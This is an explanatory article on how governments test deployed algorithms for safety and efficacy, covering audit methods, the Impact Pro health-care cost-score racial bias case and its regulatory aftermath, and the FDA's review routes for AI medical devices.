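# How governments test algorithms for safety and efficacy

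## What it means for a government to test an algorithm

An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning data into a result. Those that concern regulators take in facts about a person or a situation and return a score, a ranking or a decision, such as which applicant gets a loan, which patient gets extra care or when a car brakes. Some consist of a few rules that an official wrote by hand. Others are models, which are formulas that a computer has fitted to many past cases to predict new ones. A deployed algorithm is one that an organisation already uses with real people. Government agencies test some deployed algorithms themselves and order companies to test others, and they increasingly have to say whether an algorithm is safe and whether it works.

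Safety is whether a system avoids causing harm, and efficacy is whether it achieves the purpose for which people use it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a testing framework for British public bodies, treats the two separately. It defines safety as the ability not to harm life, property or the environment, and lists the degree to which a system fulfils its specified tasks under another heading. By contrast, under the American medical-device regulation *21 CFR § 860.7* (2012), the Food and Drug Administration weighs a device's probable benefit to health against the probable injury or illness from its use, relying only on valid scientific evidence. Outside medicine, the harm is often financial or legal, such as a wrongly refused loan or a fraud investigation of an innocent family, and it can fall on one group much more than on another.

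### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, the match between a system's predictions and what later happens, is easier to measure than safety or efficacy. It guarantees neither.

Starting in 2012, the US state of Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System that predicted every public middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly a decade of these scores with the outcomes of more than 200,000 students. The scores sorted students well. About 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group and a state average close to 90%.

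To find out whether the scores helped students, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compared students just on either side of the cut-off between risk groups. These students hardly differ, except that the school sees a different label. If those just on the high-risk side graduate more often, the label (and whatever help came with it) is the likely cause. The estimated improvement in the chance of graduating on time was 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%. Since that range includes zero, Wisconsin had no reliable evidence that its accurate system raised graduation rates. One plausible reason is how schools used the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and that nobody systematically recorded what schools did.

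An accurate system can also do damage. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing, and gives the therapy only to patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats patients who gain little and turns away those who would have gained most. The patients it turns away die sooner, as the model predicted, and an inspector who checked how well the model separates survivors from the rest would find it doing as well as before, or better.

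A third problem is that an average can hide a group for whom the system works badly. In a hypothetical screening programme, a model checks photographs of 10,000 people for an eye disease that affects one person in ten in both group A and group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Ill, and the system flags them | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Ill, and the system misses them | 90 | 40 | 130 |
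| Healthy, and the system flags them | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Healthy, and the system passes them | 7,290 | 840 | 8,130 |

A healthy person whom the system flags is a false positive, and an ill person whom it misses is a false negative. Overall, the system detects 87% of the people who are ill. It detects 90% of the 900 ill people in group A but only 60% of the 100 in group B, so it is four times as likely to miss an ill person in group B. Only a subgroup analysis, which reports the results for each group separately, can show this difference, and only if it includes the share of ill people detected. A tester would find the groups equal on two other measures. The system gives the correct answer for exactly 90% of the people in each group, because healthy people greatly outnumber ill ones, and half of the people it flags in each group are ill.

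Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed outcomes among people with the same score. Suppose the system puts the risk at 50% for everyone it flags and at 1.6% for everyone else. Among the people it doesn't flag, 130 out of 8,260 are ill, which is 1.6%, so the calibration looks perfect. Among those in group B, however, 40 out of 880 are ill, which is 4.5%, nearly three times the stated risk.

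The system also sends 18% of group A to a specialist but only 12% of group B, though the two groups are equally ill. If group B is an ethnic minority and the model has no information on ethnicity, a lawyer would look for disparate impact, which is a markedly worse result for a protected group under a rule that does not mention the group. Under American law, the gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a security firm that hires only guards who can run at a certain speed. If the rule excludes many more women than men, the firm can keep it only by showing that it is strongly connected to what the job requires.

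Results for small groups are also less precise. The 60% for group B comes from 100 ill patients, so the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about ten percentage points either way. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For group A, with 900 cases, the margin is two points. The gap between the groups is too wide for chance to explain, but its size is uncertain. With only ten ill patients in group B, the margin would be around thirty points, and a tester could not rule out chance. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases, so an agency that cares about a small group has to collect extra data on it.

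### The choices behind a model

Gaps like the one in group B usually go back to something that a person decided. Kleinberg and colleagues separate two algorithms that everyday speech runs together. The screener takes in the facts about one applicant and returns a prediction. The trainer is the procedure that produces the screener out of past cases. Once people have told the trainer what to predict, from which data and with which facts, the rest is close to mechanical, so that the place to look for discrimination is in those instructions. In the order in which an organisation normally makes them, and with the decisions about use added, the choices are these:

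1. The purpose. Wisconsin set out to score individual students. Perdomo and colleagues argue that facts about schools and districts alone would have picked out a group at least as suitable for help, at lower cost.
2. The target variable, or label: the recorded quantity that the model predicts. A police force wants good officers, but no file has a column for that. If the developer uses arrests, the model will favour applicants likely to make many arrests over those who would get on well with the neighbourhood. Arrests are then a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure.
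3. The training data. A model can learn only from cases whose outcome somebody recorded. A firm that has never hired women has no data on how women perform there.
4. The inputs, meaning the facts about each person that the model may use. Leaving out race does not remove its influence, since neighbourhood and school often go with it. Sometimes leaving it out makes things worse: if teachers write weaker references for equally able students of one race, only a model that has race among its inputs can correct for this.
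5. The threshold, the score at which the system triggers a decision. In the eye-disease example a lower threshold would mean fewer missed patients and more healthy people sent to a specialist.
6. What staff do with the output. Wisconsin recommended that schools attend to high-risk students before the others but did not oblige them to. Front-line officials who dislike a system's priorities may simply ignore it.

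How much of an algorithm an outside tester can examine depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Black-box access lets a tester submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals. White-box access lets the tester examine the whole model, including the numerical weights that training produced. Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

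Outsiders usually get only black-box access, which reveals little of the list. The tester knows the official purpose and which inputs the system accepts. If the system returns decisions, the tester can estimate the threshold by running enough trials. The target variable and the training data stay hidden. Even someone with the complete set of weights may be unable to identify them, because a fitted formula doesn't include a record of what its developers fitted it to. In Casper and colleagues' classification, only outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace a fault to the data or to a developer's decision. The sixth choice lies outside the software, so a tester has to find it in an office or a clinic.

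*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it yields evidence about the actual system. Auditors can learn what a system does by testing it while it runs, but they need records to learn why its developers built it that way. Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic about uncovering those reasons, because a court can ask which target variable a developer chose, whereas a human recruiter may not know his own reasons. They are optimistic only if the law makes organisations store the training data and the records, but some systems are retrained so often that no one keeps a copy of last week's version.

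### The means open to an agency

Two surveys cover most of what a regulator can do. *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) is from Brookings, a Washington research institute. *Auditing algorithms* (2022) is a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, made up of the four British regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications.

Mandatory disclosure requires the least from an agency. A company has to tell people that an algorithm is involved, explain a decision, or publish figures on accuracy and fairness. The agency needs a law that imposes this duty, but hardly any technical staff. Brookings warns that a vague requirement lets companies choose the statistics that flatter them, so the agency needs to draft it carefully.

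In a document review, or governance audit, officials read an organisation's policies, risk assessments and design records, and check whether the organisation followed them and whether its human reviewers actually review the algorithm's decisions. Officials need the power to demand documents, and staff who know both the law and the field where the algorithm is used. A document review is the easiest way to learn which target variable the developer chose and why, if the developer recorded both.

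Testing an algorithm's outputs, which British regulators call an empirical audit, sometimes requires no special powers. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority, for example, created digital avatars to see whether children were getting online gambling advertisements. These audits need people who can design a fair trial and do the statistics. If the public cannot access the system, as with a bank's credit model, the auditors also need a right of access. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum regards these audits as a first step because they can show that a problem exists, but generally not why it exists or how to fix it.

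A technical audit, which inspects code and data, covers more of the developer's choices than other methods. Inspectors can examine the training data, the quantity the developer told the computer to optimise, and the steps taken against bias, and they can interview the people who did the work. When Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the travel site Trivago, it found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rates. To carry out such an audit, an agency needs compulsory powers, data scientists and a secure computing environment. Britain's competition regulator can demand data and code and can compel people to attend interviews. Article 74 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems where their tasks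 require it. To get source code, an authority must also show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that it has exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a technical test when the documents are not enough to determine whether someone broke the law.

These European powers are in place before some of the rules they are meant to enforce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a 2026 amendment delayed the requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education to December 2027, and for those in regulated products to August 2028, while several member states had yet to appoint all their supervisors. American agencies have had more basic gaps. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications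 agency, quotes Alex Engler of Brookings as saying that many agencies lack the authority to make companies keep data, code and models, the authority to subpoena that material, the technical ability to audit, and the authority to set rules.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company develops or tests its system for a limited time, in conditions as close to real as possible. The Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, adds in its guide *AI regulatory sandboxes* that the company follows a plan agreed with the authority. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016. Every EU country must now have at least one sandbox for AI in operation by August 2027. Sandboxes can catch a bad choice of data or label while it is still easy to change, but they require more from an agency than an audit does, especially if it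 has to run many kinds of software on its own computers. Participation is also mostly voluntary, so the companies with most to hide can stay out. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies regulators' capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three main challenges.

An agency can also leave the testing to private auditors paid by the companies. It then needs the power to require audits and decide who may carry them out, and enough expertise to judge the results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 firms selling assurance of AI systems in the UK, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, though independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of that. One weakness of this approach is that the auditors depend on the companies they examine for income.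 The British regulators also found that anyone could enter the market and that there were no agreed standards to audit against, without which they considered an audit to be only advice.

Finally, people can bring complaints or inside information to the agency. To use complaints, the agency needs staff to sort them and the power to investigate. Someone turned down by a model seldom knows what results others got, but groups can compare theirs. Video makers on YouTube did this and documented that the site appeared to withhold advertising money from videos with LGBTQ-related words in the title. Employees know the most. Frances Haugen gave regulators and journalists thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents, and in finance some regulators pay for such information. A whistleblower may be the only source on a design choice that no test would reveal, but an agency cannot count on one coming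 forward.

### Before use and after

Testing can happen before or after a system goes into use, and the timing affects what a test can find. Premarket review, in which an agency examines a product before anyone may sell or use it, can prevent harm. Drug regulators work this way, and some scholars have proposed a similar approval agency for algorithms. But the reviewer can examine the system only under the developer's test conditions, before staff have begun to follow or ignore its advice and before the people it will be used to judge have adapted to it. The results can also become outdated. Developers retrain some models weekly or even daily, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that the earlier performance figures are no longer guaranteed after retraining.

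Postmarket monitoring collects evidence on performance and failures once a system is in use. It can measure real outcomes, but the system has already influenced them. If a model predicts heart attacks and doctors give the high-risk patients an effective drug, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, so the predictions look too high even though the system worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed nothing and is therefore useless for decisions. Monitoring only accuracy may lead a government to withdraw a helpful system or keep a harmful one.

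An agency needs to compare how people fare with the system and without it. The US Department of Education did this in 2014, when it randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt a dropout warning system. Perdomo and colleagues report that after a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but no measurable difference in the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. Agencies have to judge most systems without such a trial.

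The worth of a government test depends on what the agency could see, what it measured, and which design choices it could not examine. The same is true of academic research on Wisconsin's risk scores for students. The researchers could see the scores, the student records and the log-ins to the state's website. They measured how well the scores sorted students and whether a high-risk label changed a student's chance of graduating. They could not examine what teachers and counsellors did when they read that label, because no one had recorded it.

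## A health-care risk score that underrated Black patients

Wisconsin's dropout scores were accurate but made no measurable difference to students. American hospitals and insurers used a score to choose patients for extra care that was also accurate, but it ranked many Black patients below healthier White patients. Researchers traced the fault to the target variable, because the developer had trained the model to predict what a patient would cost.

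### How the score chose patients

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments in the hope of preventing crises that would put them in hospital. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to decide which patients to consider. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

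*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used health-care risk scores. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro. Optum, part of the insurance group UnitedHealth, sells it to hospitals.

The model used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The developer left out race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. Doctors received background information on any of their patients who scored above the 55th percentile, with a prompt to consider enrolment.

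A hospital wants to know which patients would gain most from the programme, but finding out would require comparing how each patient fares with and without the extra care. Developers instead assume that the neediest patients gain most, and look for a number that represents need. Health has no single measure, but insurers already have records of what each patient's care costs. The programmes are also partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted cost, so a developer who had chosen another target would probably have done worse in that comparison.

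### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all of them insured. They could see the model's inputs, its scores and its target variable, and could link them to later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. They got this access through a hospital and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis.

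They tested calibration twice, each time comparing Black and White patients with the same score. With R for the score and C for the cost in the following year, the first test asks whether

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White],

where E means the average. The second test replaces C with H, a patient's health, which the researchers measured mainly by counting active chronic conditions.

| Patients with similar scores | White | Black |
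|---|---|---|
| Average spending, at the median score | $4,995 | $5,147 |
| Average spending, in the top 5% of scores | $34,059 | $35,541 |
| Average number of chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The model passes a test based on cost, where the groups differ by 3% or 4%, but fails one based on illness. Black patients at the automatic cut-off had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients there. Laboratory results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, and more severe anaemia and diabetes. The researchers associate the difference in diabetes severity with a 30% difference in mortality.

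Both results can hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in medical spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose that each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a White patient's annual costs and $1,600 to a Black patient's, and that the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A White patient with four illnesses qualifies, but a Black patient with four has a predicted cost of $6,400 and needs a fifth to qualify. The model in this example predicts every patient's costs exactly, so improving its accuracy could not remove the gap.

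Lack of insurance cannot explain the lower spending, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on other possible causes: transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. In one trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The spending pattern is consistent with delayed care, as Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits but more spending on emergencies and dialysis.

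A comparison of selection rates would have missed the problem because it doesn't account for how sick patients were. Black patients were much sicker than White patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. They were also roughly 1.6 times as likely to qualify, making up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so an inspector looking for disparate impact might have concluded that the score favoured them.

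The researchers ran a simulation to estimate what share of the patients above the cut-off would have been Black without the gap. They replaced a healthier White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase measures the size of the gap, but hospitals should not expect a better model to produce it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the model was meant to predict. It also moved only Black patients up from below the cut-off, though some White patients there were very sick too.

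### Changing the target variable

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same method each time and leaving out race. The models differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The researchers trained each model on two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest. The table describes the patients each model ranked in its top 3%.

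| Target variable | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That group accounted for less of the total spending, but its share of avoidable spending hardly changed. A hospital that wants to prevent expensive emergencies would therefore lose very little by predicting illness instead of cost.

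Doctors did not make up for the choice of target. Among the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Drawing names at random from patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. This result is a reason for caution about relying on doctors to review an algorithm's output as a safeguard, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

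The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the finding. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the existing inputs and training process but had the algorithm predict an index of cost and health instead of future cost alone. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

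A regulator could look for this kind of fault without millions of records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a statistical method called AEquity, which its developers tested on the same problem with 1,024 patients, half of them Black. The method compares possible target variables and picks the one least distorted for either group. The tester still needs records of illness to compare with the records of cost.

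### When more inputs make it worse

Developers tend to give a model every available input, because extra information normally brings its predictions closer to the label. But if the label is a proxy, extra information can also move the predictions further from what users care about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* illustrates this with an example from policing. Two people have been arrested equally often, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. The police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. A model that knows the neighbourhood will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, anyone who reads the score as a forecast of crime will be misled.

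The paper includes a general proof. Let Y be the outcome that matters, Y′ the proxy, X the inputs already in the model and Z one more input. Suppose that among people with the same X, Z on average goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse. If the larger model's prediction is also linear in Z, the model without Z is closer to the truth:

E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] < E[(Ŷ_X,Z − Y)²].

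Here Ŷ_X is the prediction from X alone and Ŷ_X,Z is the prediction from both X and Z, with both models trained on the proxy. The result also holds if Z has no average relation to the true outcome. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random error, the usual advice to add more inputs generally holds. A developer can check from the records how Z relates to the proxy, but often has to judge how Z relates to the true outcome, because nobody recorded that outcome.

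The researchers tried this on an artificial dataset, released by Obermeyer's team, that imitates the hospital's records. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients, and more Black patients, at every programme size.

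Past spending reflects who has been getting care, so it helps predict future spending but adds little information about illness once the model has the diagnoses. The experiment did not test Impact Pro, whose inputs did not include race. But it means that an agency could make things worse by demanding the most accurate model if it judged accuracy by how well the model predicted cost.

### New York's letter to UnitedHealth

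On 25 October 2019, as the study came out in *Science*, two New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, David Wichmann. Linda Lacewell, head of the state's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the health commissioner, called on the company to investigate immediately, and to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Drawing on the published research, they wrote that the algorithm appeared to "inherently prioritize white patients" because it relied on historic spending.

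UnitedHealth replied in a statement that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". It added that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care, which doctors and health systems can address.

The statement about cost was true but irrelevant, since the regulators were objecting to the use of cost, and the manufacturer had by then confirmed the gap in illness on its own data. However, in the passages the Star Tribune quotes, the regulators did not specify a measure. If a company has to prove that a model is not discriminatory and may choose the test, it can choose calibration against the label.

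*New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes the letter as the first step in an investigation. Both articles cover the start of the investigation but not its outcome.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, the regulators argued that New York law prohibits insurers from relying on, producing or advancing a discriminatory algorithm. They could use this argument against UnitedHealth because it is an insurer as well as a software vendor. It would have been harder to use against a firm that only sold software to hospitals.

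Federal agencies had weaker authority. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 narrowed the definition of a device. The act excludes software for population health management and for analysing past claims to predict future use of care, which closely describes Impact Pro. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, could act against hospitals and insurers that took federal money and discriminated by race. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave it this power, but the office had no specific rule on algorithms.

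### Rules that came later

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services sent insurers a circular letter setting out what it expects of them. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, insurers should not use outside consumer data or AI systems unless a comprehensive assessment has shown that they do not unfairly discriminate between "similarly situated individuals". Insurers are also responsible for tools they buy from others. If an assessment finds a disproportionate effect on a demographic group, the insurer must look for a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, said that no state had explicitly imposed such a duty before.

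A search for alternatives could include models trained to predict a different target. However, the letter applies only to underwriting and pricing, where an insurer decides whom to cover and what to charge. Expected cost is much closer to the real purpose of those decisions than to that of a care programme. The phrase "similarly situated" also leaves open whether two patients are alike when they cost the same or when they are equally ill, which was the central question in the Impact Pro case.

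A federal disclosure rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) came closer to addressing the choice of target. ONC certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to the Department of Health and Human Services (2023). From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool with certified software had to give users access to a standard description of the tool, often called a model card. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists 31 items for such tools. They included the tool's output, intended use, unsuitable uses and training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

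A precise card for Impact Pro would have said that the tool predicted cost and was used to choose patients for extra care. A hospital committee could have seen the mismatch without running a test. But the rule did not require anyone to object, and it covered only part of the market. ONC's *Decision support interventions* extends the duty to other companies' tools if the developer of the certified product offered customers the means to use them. A hospital that bought a score separately and ran it on its claims data would not have received a card.

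ONC has now repealed the requirement. It published the proposal on 29 December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, followed on 28 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes both the model cards and the risk-management duties, including checks for drift in a model's performance. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*, 2026).

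Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an article on a health-care blog, summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal non-discrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly useful to hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That objection seems right for a fault like Impact Pro's, which a doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly notice. A hospital that wants the same information after December will have to require it in its contracts.

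Nonalgorithmic notes that many of these tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review, which leaves the non-discrimination rule as the only federal protection. The Office for Civil Rights issued that rule, 45 CFR § 92.210, under Section 1557 in 2024. It prohibits hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty falls on the organisation that uses a tool, even if only the vendor knows how it works. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the disclosure requirements as a source of information that could help clinicians comply with the rule.

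Impact Pro used age and sex, so the 2024 rule would have required a hospital to examine it. But that requirement depends on a tool's inputs, and the rule doesn't similarly require hospitals to find out what a tool predicts. A hospital could review how the score used age and sex, note that it didn't use race, and never ask whether cost was a fair measure of need.

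## How the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical AI

Congress excluded software like Impact Pro from the authority of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a company usually has to get the agency's authorization before it can sell software that reads scans or interprets heart rhythms in the United States. The FDA's list of AI devices begins in 1995 and now has more than 1,600 entries, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). People who want governments to license other algorithms tend to take the FDA as their model.

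### What a product is for

The FDA starts a review from the product's intended use, meaning what the manufacturer says it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. If one company sold a chest X-ray model to hospitals to move urgent images up the radiologist's queue, and another sold the same model to family doctors to rule out lung cancer, the FDA would treat them as different devices with different risks. A mistake in the first use delays a reading, while a mistake in the second sends a sick patient home.

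The intended use also determines how reviewers judge whether a product works. They compare its performance with the manufacturer's claim, so the wording of the claim determines whether they examine the target variable. Impact Pro would have done well as a tool for predicting costs. If the company had claimed that it found the patients who most needed care, the company would have had to defend cost as a measure of need.

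The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as bandages, and most products in this class need no review. Class II covers moderate-risk products and includes nearly all AI devices. Class III covers products that keep patients alive or could seriously injure them.

Congress excluded from the definition of a medical device programs that advise health professionals and let them check the basis of the advice. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images, which is one reason radiology accounts for more than three quarters of the FDA's list. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, developers can find it hard to tell whether their product is a device.

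Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, sold a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without an FDA review. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use themselves, according to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

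### Three routes to market

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. Two were exempt from review, and the rest had gone through one of three review routes.

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
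| 510(k) clearance | A comparable device is already legally on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device | 877 |
| De Novo | The risk is low or moderate and nothing comparable exists | That the device is safe and effective, given suitable controls | 22 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | That the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical studies | 2 |

The 510(k) route is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company picks an earlier product, called the predicate, and shows that its own product has the same intended use. If the two products also use the same technology, the company doesn't have to show anything more. If the technology differs, the company also has to show that the differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

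This comparison takes the place of a trial on patients. Suppose a company has built software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and similar software is already on sale. The company collects a few hundred stored scans, has radiologists mark the tumours, runs the software and reports what share of them it found. No patient gets different care during the test, and nobody learns whether people live longer when their doctors use the product. Windecker and colleagues note that the law does not require clinical testing on this route. One reason for the leniency is that a trial could take years, while the product may differ only slightly from one that hospitals already use.

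The leniency is justified only if the predicate is good. But the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product, and a company need not compare its product with the best one on sale. Small losses can also add up. Suppose reviewers consider a difference of two percentage points in detection too small to matter, and a product that finds 90% of tumours becomes the predicate for one that finds 88%. After five such steps, the newest product finds 80%, though each comparison looked acceptable. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that for roughly a third of the AI devices on this route, the chain of predicates leads back to products without any AI. Even a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate.

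### Updates without a new review

A manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model on new data would therefore have to apply again each time. It can avoid this by including a predetermined change control plan in its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release later versions that follow it, as long as the intended use stays the same.

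The first predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) date from 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* dates the final guidance on plans for AI to December 2024. The agency issued another version in August 2025, which National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) treats as the final one.

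The protection a plan offers depends on its tests. For example, retraining the eye-disease system might raise its detection rate from 90% to 92% in group A but lower it from 60% to 50% in group B. The overall rate would still rise from 87% to 87.8%, because nine out of ten patients with the disease are in group A. The company could release this version if the plan set a minimum only for the overall rate, but a minimum for each group could prevent the release.

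### Evidence on patients and recalls

For most AI devices, nobody has published evidence on whether patients do better. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 devices that the FDA had authorised by early December 2025, using the trial registration numbers in the agency's public summaries and a literature search for studies of each product. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health. In radiology, they found trials for three of the 1,059 devices.

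The search would miss a trial that a company ran but neither cited in its summary nor published under the product's name. Not every product needs a trial that measures patient survival, however. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber only needs to be accurate. But if software sets the order in which radiologists read scans, its value to patients depends on how staff respond, which can't be tested on stored images.

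The FDA also sees more than the public record shows. A company's summary is short, and much of its full application, including detailed test reports, stays confidential. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that the agency has non-public ways to monitor products already on sale, and that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean oversight is poor. A test missing from a summary may therefore still have been done, but hospitals and patients can't judge the result for themselves.

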